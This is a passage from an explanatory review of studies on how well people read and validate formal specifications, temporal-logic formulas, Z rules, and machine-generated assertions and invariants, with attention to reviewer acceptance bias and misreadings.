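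Drawing permitted runs did not guarantee a right answer, either. Correct answers tended to come with runs that satisfied the specification when it was valid, but when it was invalid, the wrong answers were more likely to come with such runs. For example, someone who wrongly approves the invented specification can support the decision with three winning runs through row 6 or above. Someone else might reject it, mistakenly thinking that the robot could drive straight into the red player, which the second line forbids. That person gets the point for answering "invalid", but an engineer who acted on the objection would look for the fault in the wrong place.

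Hurley and colleagues suggest that constructing examples may draw attention to a small part of what the specification allows. One participant avoided this by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If the robot could not be caught, the participant checked whether it could still be late. This is the same search as in the invented case, starting from failure. Only six participants mentioned both safety and reaching the goal in their comments, so it is unclear how many others worked this way.

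Hurley and colleagues could not establish what made a specification hard. Participants answered the hardest question correctly 32% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. That question contained a negation, but people did about as well as usual on other questions that had negations and were of similar or lower complexity. Confidence was again a poor guide to accuracy, as it did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers in any group. People with more experience in science and engineering were more confident, and this link was stronger on the questions they got wrong.

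### How well the experiments agree

The rise from 45% to 65% is not simply progress, given the different number of answers on offer. One way to allow for this is to suppose that people either know an answer or guess blindly:

accuracy = k + (1 − k) × chance

Here k, the share of answers they know, is about 18% in the first experiment and 30% in the second. The model is crude, since a person with an acceptance bias does not guess blindly, but it suggests that most correct answers in the first experiment could have been luck. Excluding people who gave up may explain some of the remaining gap. The second experiment also wrote the logical operators as words for everyone, but its specifications were longer, with 43 to 97 symbols.

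The two studies had different results on acceptance bias. In the first, people judged valid specifications much more accurately than ones that allowed a loss. In the second, whether a specification was valid had no significant effect on accuracy. The second study collected fewer than a third as many judgements, so it could have missed a real difference. Its design may also have offset the bias, because in two of the three groups approving a specification took three runs and rejecting it took only one, which gave tired participants a reason to reject. Neither explanation has been tested, so the evidence for a strong acceptance bias in this task comes mostly from one experiment.

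If readers in the second experiment were unbiased, with 65% accuracy on both valid and invalid specifications, they would have rejected 65 of every 100 invalid specifications and 35 of every 100 valid ones. That is a d′ of about 0.8, slightly higher than the 0.6 for the programmers who judged postconditions. Hurley and colleagues consider accuracy between 60% and 70% unacceptable for most practical uses.

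Both teams are cautious about applying their results to real robots. Most of their participants were novices who had never seen such a task, whereas a company would presumably train its reviewers. Only seven people in the second experiment rated their familiarity with formal methods above 3, so we can learn almost nothing about specialists from it. Everyone took part in a single session, but much of the research that finds strong benefits from active learning covers a semester or more. Participants who approved a faulty specification missed out on a small payment, while a professional might lose a job. Participants also didn't know how often the game's specifications were wrong, and an experienced reviewer would have a rough idea.

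The game was abstract, so people might do better or worse with a real machine. A specialist who has worked with a machine for years may spot a dangerous omission that no novice would see. But the game also had an unusually clear goal. The researchers needed to know the right answers, so they chose a game where winning is so easy to define that a computer could have checked every case. Real owners want things like "watch out for nearby cyclists", which are much harder to write down. Hurley and colleagues argue that people who struggle with a simple intention will probably do worse with a complicated one. This is plausible for the same people with the same tools, but a trained team with better tools might perform differently.

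### Claims that formulas are interpretable

Siu and colleagues also surveyed 25 papers claiming that people could interpret formal specifications, and found that none had tested its formulas on outside readers. The 25 came from 38 results of a Web of Science database search for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mention temporal logic together with words such as "interpretable" or "transparent". Three of the 25 cited social science in support of their methods, but none built the cited findings into its algorithm. A single search of one database will miss some papers, but the result suggests that tests on readers were at least rare.

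The researchers therefore advise their field to stop claiming broadly that formal specifications are inherently interpretable, or that their interpretability is a practical advantage. They think a claim of interpretability should specify the readers and the task and include evidence, much as a claim of accuracy includes a number and a dataset. Siu told MIT News that researchers confuse having a precise meaning with being interpretable to humans. He does not want to abandon specifications as explanations, but thinks researchers need to pay much more attention to how specifications are presented and how people work with them.

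Hurley and colleagues acknowledge that validation is an unusually demanding test, because the reader has to foresee every consequence of a policy. A formula might still help an engineer find out why one particular run failed. Neither experiment included a group that judged the robot from something else, such as videos of its behaviour, so the experiments don't show that specifications are worse than the alternatives. But in oversight schemes, specifications are meant to help people approve whole systems, and the advice seems justified for that purpose.

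In *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran (2026) present a method that describes a robot's policy in what they call a "human-interpretable form". They introduce three scores for explanation quality, all of which a program can calculate. Conciseness is higher for formulas with fewer conditions, consistency is higher when repeated training produces similar formulas, and strictness is higher for formulas that use "and" rather than "or". A formula with one condition for the task and one for safety gets the top conciseness score even if the safety condition is the wrong one. Shorter formulas may well be easier to read, but the score doesn't measure whether a reader would notice the error.

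As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated either experiment. The closest later study is *Augmenting, Not Replacing* (Halili, Spoletini and Grubb, 2025), in which students in a classroom learned LTL and then interpreted formulas with and without descriptions from a language model. Explaining what a formula means is a smaller task than searching everything it permits for a failure, so even a good result in that study would not show that people can find the failures a formula allows.

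In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people used menus to describe how a stretch of behaviour should begin or end, then watched matching videos of an agent. One participant saw nothing suspicious in eight videos and changed the query. Such a tool makes it easier to look for bad behaviour, but eight harmless runs can't show that every run is harmless, just as three winning runs in the grid game can't show that every run wins.

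Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, recognise that LTL is difficult for non-experts. They had six language models translate 15 written requirements into LTL, five times each, and explain every formula in English so that people without training could check it. Their research questions are about how accurate and consistent the models are. Testing whether the explanations help non-experts catch a wrong formula would take a separate experiment with readers.

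## Why do even trained readers misread formal statements?

Unfamiliar symbols caused only some of the trouble in the robot game. Even trained readers can misjudge what an operator means, draw a false conclusion from a formula they understand, or stop checking too soon.

### What "always", "until" and "eventually" mean

Greenman and colleagues found so many mistakes with "always" in a study that had four rounds over two years. They wanted to find errors that experts would not think to test for. In the first round, 90 students on a university logic course wrote translation questions for one another, and software steered later students towards the questions that caused disagreement. The researchers then put the most productive questions to three more groups. Most questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

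| Group | Wrong answers, LTL to English | Wrong answers, English to LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students from the next year's course | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers with some experience of LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who reasoned aloud | 24% | 47% |

All three groups did better at reading formulas than at writing them. This is encouraging for oversight, because a reviewer mainly reads. But a specification usually contains several formulas. If a reader misreads 15% of formulas, as the researchers did, and the errors are independent, the chance of reading all ten formulas in a specification correctly is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%.

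Translation may also be too easy a test. Someone who translates `Red U Green` as "red is on until green is on" gives an acceptable answer without revealing what they think "until" means, so Greenman and colleagues also asked whether particular traces satisfied particular formulas. Their results point to three common misconceptions. In the table, → stands for "if … then".

| Formula | What people often take it to mean | What it means | A trace that separates the two |
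|---|---|---|---|
| `Red → X(X(X(Red)))` | Whenever red is on, it is on again three steps later. | If red is on in the first state, it is on in the fourth. | Red is off, then on, then off for good. The formula holds, but the common reading does not. |
| `Red U Green` | Red stays on until green comes on, or for ever if green never does. | Green comes on at some point, and red is on until then. | Red is on for ever and green never comes on. The common reading holds, but the formula does not. |
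| `F(Red ∧ X(G(¬Red)))` | Red is on exactly once. | At some point red is on and then never comes on again. | Red is on, off, on, then off for good. The formula holds, but the common reading does not. |

Four of the researchers and four of the 11 students who reasoned aloud misread the first formula. It has no G ("always") in front, but they read it as if it did. People writing formulas from English tended to make the opposite mistake, leaving out an "always" that the English required. An author can therefore omit a necessary G and a reviewer can read the formula as if it were there, in which case they agree on a meaning the formula doesn't have.

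About half of the 57 students misread "until" in the way the table shows, and so did nine of the 11 who reasoned aloud and two of the researchers. Some readers made a different mistake and thought red has to go off when green comes on, but it may stay on. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) sets the two readings side by side to introduce a tutoring program based on these misconceptions.

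People make the error in the third formula mostly when writing formulas, not reading them. Twelve students in the second round, three in the fourth and two formal-methods researchers made it when asked to express "the red light is on in exactly one state". They seem to have assumed that F refers to the first red state, although it can refer to any of them. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

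Several of these misreadings make a formula seem stricter than it is. A reader who adds an "always", or who thinks red has to go off when green comes on, believes the formula rules out behaviour it permits, and so will tend to approve specifications that are too loose. The misconception about "until" in the table makes the formula seem looser than it is, because people think green is optional when the formula requires it. Misread operators could therefore explain some of the acceptance bias in reviews, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

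Hearing students reason aloud helped the researchers distinguish slips, such as ticking the wrong box, from mistaken beliefs about the logic. The students' explanations supported the evidence for the main misconceptions, which also appeared when the questions were about a locomotive instead of lights and when words such as `always` replaced single letters. Unlike engineers, participants had no software to help them. But Greenman and colleagues point out that a checking tool can miss such an error if the system and the formula are wrong in the same way, because the two won't conflict.

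A sequel, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, covers a version of the logic for traces that end, which suits tasks such as a single delivery by the warehouse robot. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues tested two classes of British students and 24 people from a research symposium on this logic and its use in AI. The students described 16% of formulas wrongly in both years, and the symposium group 20%. Writing formulas was again harder, with error rates of 21% and 25% for the students and 34% for the symposium group. The symposium group was not necessarily worse than the students, because its members answered only some of the questions and many were short of time. In a separate course on embedded systems, beginners described 48% of formulas wrongly before their lecture on LTL and 39% wrongly on a harder set of questions afterwards.

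Many mistakes concerned the end of the trace. Consider this formula:

`G(Red → X(¬Red ∧ X(Red)))`

One formula requires that whenever red is on, it is off in the next state and on again in the one after that. Seven answers described this as a blinking light, and one added that the trace must have at least three states. But every red state requires another red state two steps later, and a finite trace ends, so the formula holds only if the red light never comes on. A reader can understand each operator and still miss this, because the contradiction appears only when the reader follows the rule to the end of the trace.

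### Sentences that look like English

Writing operators as words can also cause misunderstandings. One of the languages in the first LTL study used `after(x)` to mean that x holds in the next state. Some students wrote formulas like `Red after (not Red)`, using `after` to join two statements as in English. The language silently inserted an "and" before `after`, which produced a legal formula with the wrong meaning. Its maintainers agreed to change this, and the researchers renamed the operator `next_state` for later students.

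Pattern languages replace formulas with English sentences that have exact definitions. An engineer picks a sentence such as "if R holds, then S holds after at most 1 second" and fills in R and S. In *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, Henkel, Hauff and colleagues tested whether people interpret such sentences as defined. They recruited 36 participants, mostly computer scientists and requirements engineers, through their own contacts, including some at a car manufacturer. Each participant saw 17 sentences with four timing diagrams apiece and judged whether each diagram obeyed the sentence. Software determined the right answers.

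The 26 people who had never used the language were right 75% of the time, and the 10 who had were right 79% of the time. The difference was not significant. Guessing would give 50%. Some phrases caused far more trouble than others.

| Phrase | Difficult case | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| "if R holds, then S holds as well" | S also holds for a time without R, which the sentence allows. | 64% |
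| "R holds after at most [a number of] seconds" | R starts in time but does not last. The definition requires it to last. | 53% |
| "if R holds, then S holds after at most 1 second" | R and S hold at the same time, which the sentence allows. | 47% |
| "once R becomes satisfied, …" | R already holds when the diagram begins. The rule applies only if R changes from false to true. | 11–17% |

The scores for the last phrase are much worse than guessing, so most people must have misread it in the same way. They seem to have assumed that R was false before the diagram began and had just become true. Asking several colleagues to review such a sentence would help little, because most of them would make the same mistake.

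The phrase "after at most" had two meanings in the language. In a plain sentence, R had to keep holding once it started. In a sentence with "if", S only had to hold briefly. Readers could not tell from the words alone that the meaning had changed. About 90% of answers to questions about the second meaning were correct. Henkel and colleagues noticed the inconsistency while preparing the study and left it in to see whether it would affect the results.

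Scores correlated strongly with self-rated experience in formal logic (0.65). The correlation with experience in requirements engineering was weaker (0.23) and not significant, and both the best and the worst scorers reported a lot of that experience. Logic training helped most with "if R holds, then S holds as well". In the difficult case, 73% of the 30 people with more training answered correctly, compared with one of the six with little or none. Training hardly helped with "once R becomes satisfied", which the better-trained group got right only 13% to 20% of the time.

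Henkel and colleagues conclude that the language is understandable. They deliberately chose difficult cases, and participants did well on the sentences that industry uses most, with 99% of answers about "it is always the case that R holds" correct. These results reasonably support using the language to communicate ordinary requirements. But a reviewer looking for faults also needs to read the unusual cases correctly. The researchers also expect accuracy to be lower for real requirements, where R and S may stand for complicated expressions.

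A more restricted interface may avoid some of these problems. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents*, participants had no training in logic but did very well at choosing and interpreting queries through menus. The software translated their choices into finite-trace LTL. Their errors arose mainly because some confused "behind" with "in front of" when describing cars on a road, and others did not understand the constraints on the agent's movements and mostly ignored them. The queries described short stretches of behaviour, so the result does not extend to judging everything a specification permits.

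### Conclusions that do not follow

A reader who understands "if" can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. By the 1990s, psychologists knew that people make systematic errors when reasoning with "if", "not", "all" and "some" in ordinary language, and many software engineers hoped that formal notation would prevent them. In *Reasoning about formal software specifications*, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot (1996) found many of the same errors in people reading statements in Z, a specification language based on set theory and logic.

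Take the rule `forklift moving ⇒ lamp on` from the warehouse, where ⇒ is Z's symbol for "if … then". It supports two conclusions:

- The forklift is moving, so the lamp is on.
- The lamp is off, so the forklift is not moving.

Two other conclusions are tempting but do not follow from the rule:

- The forklift is not moving, so the lamp is off.
- The lamp is on, so the forklift is moving.

Both are false in the warehouse, because the lamp comes on one step before the forklift moves. In Henkel and colleagues' study, people who thought that S could not hold without R made the same kind of error.

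In *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot tested such inferences in four experiments with 120 people who knew Z. Participants had almost five years' experience on average, and nearly all had studied formal logic. The experiment on "if" had 40 participants. Half saw rules about colours and shapes, and the other half saw rules about realistic systems, such as a nuclear reactor or a library database. Both groups chose from four conclusions, one of which was that nothing followed.

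Participants drew the first kind of conclusion correctly 98% of the time, but the second, which involves reasoning backwards from the lamp, only 83% of the time. The paper reports accuracies of 73% and 85% for the two fallacies but contradicts itself about which was harder. Its ranking assigns the lower accuracy to reasoning from "the forklift is not moving", whereas its text and statistical model indicate that reasoning from "the lamp is on" was harder. Either way, trained people often drew a conclusion when none followed.

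One cause is matching bias, the tendency to choose whatever a rule mentions and overlook any "not" in front of it. The standard demonstration uses the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other". The correct choice is A and 7, since an A behind the 7 would break the rule, but many people choose A and 3. People still tend to choose A and 3 when the rule changes to "if there is an A, there is not a 3". That choice is now correct, but they apparently make it because the rule mentions those two cards.

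The Z experiment had a similar trap. One rule stated that if the shape was a circle before an operation, the colour afterwards was not blue. Participants learned that the colour was not blue and had to decide what they could conclude about the shape. They could conclude nothing, but one of the options, "the shape was a circle", repeated the words of the rule. The group with colours and shapes showed signs of matching bias in both fallacies.

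Realistic content helped in this experiment, where accuracy was 90% with rules about real systems and 79% with colours and shapes. Vinter and colleagues warn against generalising from this, because in their other studies the group with abstract material did better on many tasks. Loomes and Vinter (1996), in *Formal methods*, also report that realistic and believable content can improve or damage reasoning. Readers who know a field can use that knowledge to fill in steps they would get wrong with abstract material. But they can also accept a conclusion because they already believe it, which psychologists call belief bias. A specialist who knows that forklifts always stop at the bay door might not notice that the rules never require it.

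Sometimes rewriting a rule can remove a difficult inference. Vinter and colleagues use the rule `current ≠ target ⇒ report = Miss` from a missile system. If the report is a hit, the reader has to reason backwards to conclude that the missile is at its target. The rule `report = Hit ⇒ current = target` means the same thing, because every report is either a hit or a miss, and it allows the reader to reason forwards. The researchers fitted a model to their data that predicts errors from the kind of inference, the content and the reader's experience. For a novice, it gives these chances of missing the conclusion:

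| Version of the rule | Single letters as names | Realistic names |
|---|---|---|
| backwards inference | 40% | 21% |
| forwards inference | 7% | 3% |

For an expert reading a rule with realistic names, rewriting the rule cuts the risk from 4.4% to 0.5%. These figures are rough because the model accounts for only 18% of the variation in the answers, and its authors call it tentative. But a reduction is plausible, and a program that writes summaries could choose the easier form with little extra work. The program would have to know which question the reader will ask, though. The original rule states directly that the report is a miss if the missile is not at its target. With the rewritten rule, a reader has to reason backwards to reach that conclusion.

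Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot (1997) report in *Quantified reasoning in formal specification* that errors with "all" and "some" also carry over to formal notation. One such error is to conclude that some forklifts are electric because all forklifts have lamps and some vehicles with lamps are electric. In their pilot study, every participant made the same mistake in translating one simple piece of Z into English. The researchers point out that team reviews may miss such errors because colleagues who reason the same way won't correct one another.

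Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, reached a more favourable conclusion about Z. They tested 25 Austrian students about two months into a course on the language. The students correctly answered 83% of questions about a single "if … then" and did equally well when the rule appeared in the equivalent form "not A, or B". Their score was 66% when one implication was nested inside another, and 79% across all implication questions. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer write that the Hertfordshire findings "do not necessarily hold", since only nested implications led to misunderstandings.

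The Austrian students' score of 79% equals the Hertfordshire group's score with abstract rules, so the disagreement between the two sets of results is partly about whether one error in five is good or bad. That rate is good after two months of teaching but worrying for someone approving a safety rule. The tasks also differed. The Austrian students mostly received a small specification with input data and chose the possible results, which requires less backward reasoning than the inferences that experienced Z users had trouble with. Neither study tested whether people could find a fault in a whole specification.

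Students in Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer's study scored lowest, at 63%, on operations that leave something unspecified. Suppose a Z operation says that the warehouse robot's position increases by one but does not mention its load. In an ordinary program, the load would stay the same. In Z, an operation that may change the robot's state lets the load take any value unless it is specified, so the robot may drop it on the way. The researchers think that students read the specifications as if they were programs. Some students in the first LTL study likewise assumed that lights stay as they are unless a formula changes them. A specification with such a gap is too loose, even though each line in it may be correct.

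### Searching for agreement

Even a reader who understands a specification and reasons correctly has to decide which cases to think about. In a 1960 experiment, Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed a rule such as "numbers that go up by two", tried sets like 8, 10, 12, and heard each time that the set obeyed the rule. The actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order. A set such as 1, 2, 10 would have exposed the mistake, but people tended not to try sets that their own guess ruled out. Psychologists call this tendency confirmation bias.

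Reviewers can make a similar mistake by checking only that the specification permits the good runs they think of. This check can reveal that the specification is too strict, but not that it is too loose. To discover that, they have to think of a bad run and check whether the specification forbids it.

Starting from a bad run takes more effort because the reader has to imagine something nobody intends and keep track of one or more negatives, such as "not permitted" or "never outside". Siu and colleagues cite psychological evidence that people take longer to process negative information and tend to avoid mental effort. They suspect their participants stopped at the first winning plan, which would be satisficing, or accepting the first answer that seems good enough. They also mention status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, which would favour approving a specification that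 someone has already written.

Together, these ideas plausibly explain acceptance bias, but they come mostly from other tasks. The closest evidence from trained readers concerns the blinking-light formula, this time on traces that never end. Several people in the first LTL study wrote that it makes the red light blink forever. A blinking light satisfies the formula, but so does a light that never comes on. Greenman and colleagues interpret the error as a kind of confirmation bias, and suggest that people might have avoided it if they had also had to give one trace that satisfied the formula and one that didn't. But examples may not help, since accuracy did not rise significantly when Hurley and colleagues had people construct runs.

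Software researchers have used Wason's selection task to argue that testers fail to look for evidence against their beliefs. *Software testing education* (2024) objects that people's reasoning depends on context as well as logic, so a poor score on the task need not reveal a general failing. Matching bias also casts doubt on the argument, because someone who turns over the 3 may simply be choosing a card that the rule mentions. If failing to look for contrary evidence is a fixed habit, warning reviewers about it may do little, but if people respond to how they understand the task, asking reviewers to find a way for the robot to fail could change what they look for.

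Real reviewers may also face a **prevalence effect**, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments by the group suggest that rarity mainly makes people more inclined to say that nothing is there, so a reviewer like Ada from the first section would respond more like Ben.

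No study appears to have tested this effect on people who review formal statements, so applying it to specifications is an inference. A visual search takes seconds and people do hundreds in a row, whereas a reviewer may spend an hour on one specification. If the effect does carry over, experiments with many faulty specifications will overstate how well reviewers perform at work, where faults are presumably less common. Half of the specifications in Siu and colleagues' experiment were invalid, and people still leaned towards approval, so rarity can't be the only cause of the bias. Siu and colleagues leave open how this bias would interact with a reviewer's sense of how often a system is wrong. They expect memories of particular cases to influence reviewers more than the actual rate of faults. If so, a recent accident could make a reviewer more suspicious for a time, even if faults were as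 rare as before.

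## Can programmers spot wrong assertions and invariants generated by a machine?

Much of the evidence on misreading comes from statements about lights, shapes and simple games, but software engineers review formal statements about real code, and programs now generate many of these. Some are assertions, lines of code that test a condition and raise an error if it is false. Others are invariants, conditions that hold throughout a program's run. Language models can write assertions from a function's documentation, and older tools infer invariants from a program's recorded runs, much as other software learns temporal-logic formulas from a robot's recorded behavior. Reviewing these assertions and invariants is similar to reviewing a machine-written summary of a model.

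Generated statements can be useful. In *Intent Formalization* (2026), Shuvendu Lahiri reports that postconditions written by language models caught one in eight of the real bugs collected from large Java projects. But programmers still have to sort the right statements from the wrong ones.

### Assertions from a language model

In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, reviewed ten functions each. Every function came with its code, a short description and a postcondition that an older OpenAI model had written. Participants had to assume the code was correct and decide whether the postcondition was too. Half of the 52 postconditions were incorrect, meaning they could raise an error even when the function returned a correct result.

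Participants rejected 49% of the incorrect postconditions and 26% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. A reviewer with the same d′ but no bias towards acceptance would reject 62% of the incorrect postconditions and 38% of the correct ones. Acceptance bias therefore lowered the share of incorrect postconditions that participants rejected by about 13 percentage points. Without this bias, they would still have missed 38% of the errors, because they were not very good at distinguishing correct postconditions from incorrect ones.

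They did especially badly on the function that returns the elements two lists share. Its incorrect postcondition was

`assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1 if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])`

Here `l1` and `l2` are the two lists and `ret` is the function's result. The part in square brackets builds a new list from the values in `l1` that also occur in `l2` and occur exactly once in `ret`. The assertion then compares the result with this new list, sorted. If `l1` is [1, 1, 2] and `l2` is [1, 4], the right answer is [1], and the assertion works as follows:

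1. The first 1 in `l1` occurs in `l2` and occurs once in `ret`, so it goes into the new list.
2. The second 1 passes the same two tests, so it goes in as well.
3. The 2 does not occur in `l2`, so it stays out.
4. The new list is [1, 1], which differs from [1], so the assertion raises an error on a right answer.

The postcondition goes wrong when `l1` contains repeats. Its condition `ret.count(value) == 1` looks like a safeguard against them, but it counts repeats in the result, not in `l1`. Only 10% of the people who saw this postcondition rejected it. It passes on both sample calls in the function's description because neither has a repeat in `l1`, so trying it on those samples would not have revealed the error.

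Kaufman and Murali give separate figures for five functions, the three with the largest gap between accuracy on the correct and the incorrect version and two with a small gap. Converted into rejections, they look like this:

| Function | Rejected the incorrect version | Rejected the correct version |
|---|---|---|
| `common` (the shared elements) | 10% | 8% |
| `match_parens` | 82% | 82% |
| `has_close_elements` | 18% | 23% |
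| `any_int` | 75% | 18% |
| `choose_num` | 60% | 39% |

For the first three functions, people gave almost the same answers whether the postcondition was right or wrong. They accepted both versions of `common` and rejected both versions of `match_parens`. These are extreme cases, and each percentage is based on only about 14 judgements, but they show that the overall averages combine some statements that people judge quite well with others that they judge no better than guessing.

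People were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, averaging between 3.98 and 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 5. Kaufman and Murali also found no evidence that accuracy depended on programming experience, skill in Python, practice in writing assertions or use of language models.

Response time was more informative. People who caught an incorrect postcondition took 123 seconds on average, and people who accepted one took 97. On correct postconditions, right and wrong answers took about equally long (103 and 108 seconds). The extra time may be spent building a counterexample once something looks odd, so requiring reviewers to spend two minutes on each statement would not necessarily help. In the second robot experiment, drawing runs roughly doubled the time without a clear gain in accuracy.

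### How programmers checked the assertions

Ten more programmers reviewed one postcondition for each of these five functions while thinking aloud. Kaufman and Murali identified five strategies in what they said:

- Clause comparison, in which the programmer matches each condition in the assertion with one in the function or its description.
- A logic walk-through, which follows the data through the assertion step by step.
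- Positive examples, meaning particular inputs and outputs that satisfy the assertion.
- Negative examples, meaning particular inputs and outputs of the function on which the assertion fails.
- Intuition, a judgement without any systematic check.

Participants often used clause comparison on the easier postconditions. It works well when a condition is missing, and one participant quickly noticed that the assertion for `any_int` did not require whole numbers. It helps less with the faulty assertion for `common`, because "shared", "sorted" and "without repeats" each have a plausible counterpart in the code.

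Of the five methods, only negative examples can prove an assertion wrong by themselves. Participants used them in 18 of the 29 cases where they thought a postcondition was incorrect, but in 14 of those 18 they already suspected a fault and wanted to confirm it. They occasionally looked for a negative example even when an assertion seemed right. They relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 reviews and got seven of those 12 wrong.

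The ten participants gave surprisingly few wrong answers, 11 in all. Each person saw three incorrect postconditions and two correct ones, so the totals imply that the group rejected 24 of the 30 incorrect postconditions and five of the 20 correct ones. The hit rate was therefore 80%, compared with an average of 49% for the same five functions in the main experiment, and the false alarm rate was also lower. Having to explain a judgement aloud may make people more careful. But the group was small, a researcher was listening, and no comparison group worked in silence, so it would take another experiment to test this.

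### English comments beside the assertion

Many tools put an English explanation next to a formal statement. Kaufman and Murali tested whether this helps readers by showing each postcondition either alone or with one of four kinds of comment. An exact comment meant the same as the postcondition. An over-specified comment added a condition, an under-specified one left a condition out, and an incorrect one did both. For the correct version of `common`, for example, the under-specified comment mentioned that the result is sorted but not that its elements are unique.

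Comments did not help overall, although the researchers had predicted before collecting data that they would. Even exact comments brought no significant gain over no comment. People took longer with an exact comment, about 115 seconds compared with 94 without one, apparently because they compared the two texts.

The odds of a right answer were 42% lower with under-specified comments than with exact ones. Accuracy was also lower with under-specified comments (54%) than with no comments (63%), though Kaufman and Murali present this second comparison only as an anecdote. Yet confidence was higher with under-specified comments (4.25) than with none (3.99). Readers who understand a simple English comment may feel that they also understand the code beside it.

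The evidence for harm is moderate (p = 0.037, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). The experiment also cannot exclude a small benefit from good comments, since it had only about 144 judgements for each kind of comment. There is reason to expect little benefit for these participants, though, because they could all read Python. An exact comment restates the assertion, which can help someone who cannot read the code, but it adds nothing about what the function is supposed to do. A human-resources manager who has to approve logical rules might gain more from a translation, and would also be less able to notice that it leaves something out.

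### Invariants inferred from program runs

Daikon, a tool from the early 2000s, infers invariants without a language model. It fills in about three dozen templates, such as "x is never null" or "x is at most y", with every possible combination of the program's variables. It then runs the program on a set of tests, discards any candidate invariant that a run violates, and reports most of the rest. If the tests are few or too similar, the report includes properties that held in those runs only by coincidence. Similarly, a formula learned from 50 deliveries on a day when the forklift was under repair may not hold on other days.

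Staats, Hong and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding User Understanding*, asked 30 students at two South Korean universities to sort invariants generated by Daikon into right and wrong. Each student received one Java class for a stack, a matrix or a polynomial, printed on paper with between 84 and 127 invariants. Between 17% and 35% of the invariants were wrong. Students had to decide whether the code, as written, could ever violate each invariant. They were therefore checking the invariants' fidelity to code they could read. Someone reading a summary of a neural network has no readable code to compare it with.

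On average, students misjudged between 26.1% and 58.6% of the wrong invariants, depending on the class and the university. For the right invariants, the paper's abstract gives a range of 9.1% to 31.7%. The introduction gives 39.8% as the upper end, but the detailed results match the abstract, with a lowest average accuracy of 68.3% on right invariants. Individual students varied far more than these averages. Among those who judged the polynomial class at one university, the weakest caught 7% of the wrong invariants and the strongest caught 86%.

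Most students missed an error in what Daikon inferred about the operation that returns the top item of a stack. If the stack is empty, the operation returns `null`, Java's marker for "nothing". Daikon inferred that the result is `null` exactly when the stack is empty. But a program can also put a `null` on the stack, and the operation can then return `null` even though the stack isn't empty. Daikon's tests had not exposed this case.

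Staats and colleagues found that in the most widely missed errors, the tool's conclusion matched the reader's expectations, but an unusual case contradicted both. Another example was an invariant that a matrix's stored data equals the data just put into it. It looks trivially true, but Daikon's own equality function returns "false" when it compares one `null` with another. This kind of error is serious for an overseer because a summary that wrongly rules out some behaviour hides it, and the reader is most likely to accept the summary where it matches their expectations.

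Such cases explain only part of the difficulty. Most invariants were neither obvious nor impossible for the students, and any group had at most six that no student got right. The researchers looked for links between difficulty and program size, invariant length, the operators used, and students' grades and years of programming, but found none that was strong or consistent. Students who did well overall tended to be the ones who got the hard invariants right, so the differences between students were not just luck.

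Both groups were better at recognising correct invariants than incorrect ones. To explain the newer result, Kaufman and Murali suggest that programmers may trust AI-generated statements too readily. But students in 2012 showed the same pattern with a tool that used no language model, so trust in AI cannot be the whole explanation. Kaufman and Murali also suggest that refuting a statement takes more mental work than confirming it, which fits both studies.

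The conditions were also hard. Students had 35 or 60 minutes for the whole set, or between 24 and 42 seconds per invariant, well under half the time the Python programmers took per postcondition. The students also could not run anything. A professional with a computer and more time would probably do better, though a reviewer facing several hundred generated statements might well work at the students' pace.

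### When a checker points to the errors

In *Invariant Inference for Static Checking*, Nimmer and Ernst (2002) studied 41 experienced programmers, most of them graduate students, and concluded that users "effortlessly discard poor suggestions" from Daikon. When Daikon had only a handful of sample runs to learn from, between 35% and 63% of its suggested invariants were wrong, depending on the program.

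Unlike the Korean students, the programmers had help from ESC/Java, a program that checks code without running it. Their task was to add, correct and delete statements until ESC/Java no longer issued warnings. It took 5 to 15 seconds to run and listed each statement it could not verify. A programmer could go to that statement and work out whether to delete it, without having to read all the invariants to find the wrong ones.

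In people's final versions, 98% of the statements were verifiable for two of the three programs, one of which was the same stack class. The figure was 88% for the third, a queue, which nobody finished in the hour allowed. Programmers who started from Daikon's worst output left no larger share of wrong statements than anyone else. Daikon also helped people finish the task. Excluding the queue, 71% of those who had Daikon or a rival tool finished, compared with 36% of those who had neither.

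In one case the programmers' judgement failed, much as the students' did. One program stored items in trees, and in Daikon's smaller sets of sample runs every parent happened to have a lower number than its child. The textbook diagrams given to participants had the same accidental pattern. Some participants believed the resulting invariants and wasted time trying to prove them, but the warnings did not go away, so the mistake could not go unnoticed.

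The two studies contrast strongly, but the comparison is indirect. Neither compared people with and without a checker, and "easy" comes from interviews with Nimmer and Ernst's participants, whereas Staats and colleagues counted errors. The standard of correctness also differed. In Nimmer and Ernst's version of the stack, one condition is that stored items are never `null`. Removing an item then yields `null` only if the stack was empty, so nearly the same statement that misled the Korean students is correct. Staats and colleagues had removed all conditions on how other code may use the class. Some of their students may have made the assumption, reasonable for a programmer but risky for a reviewer, that nobody would store a `null`.

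### Tests that record a fault as correct

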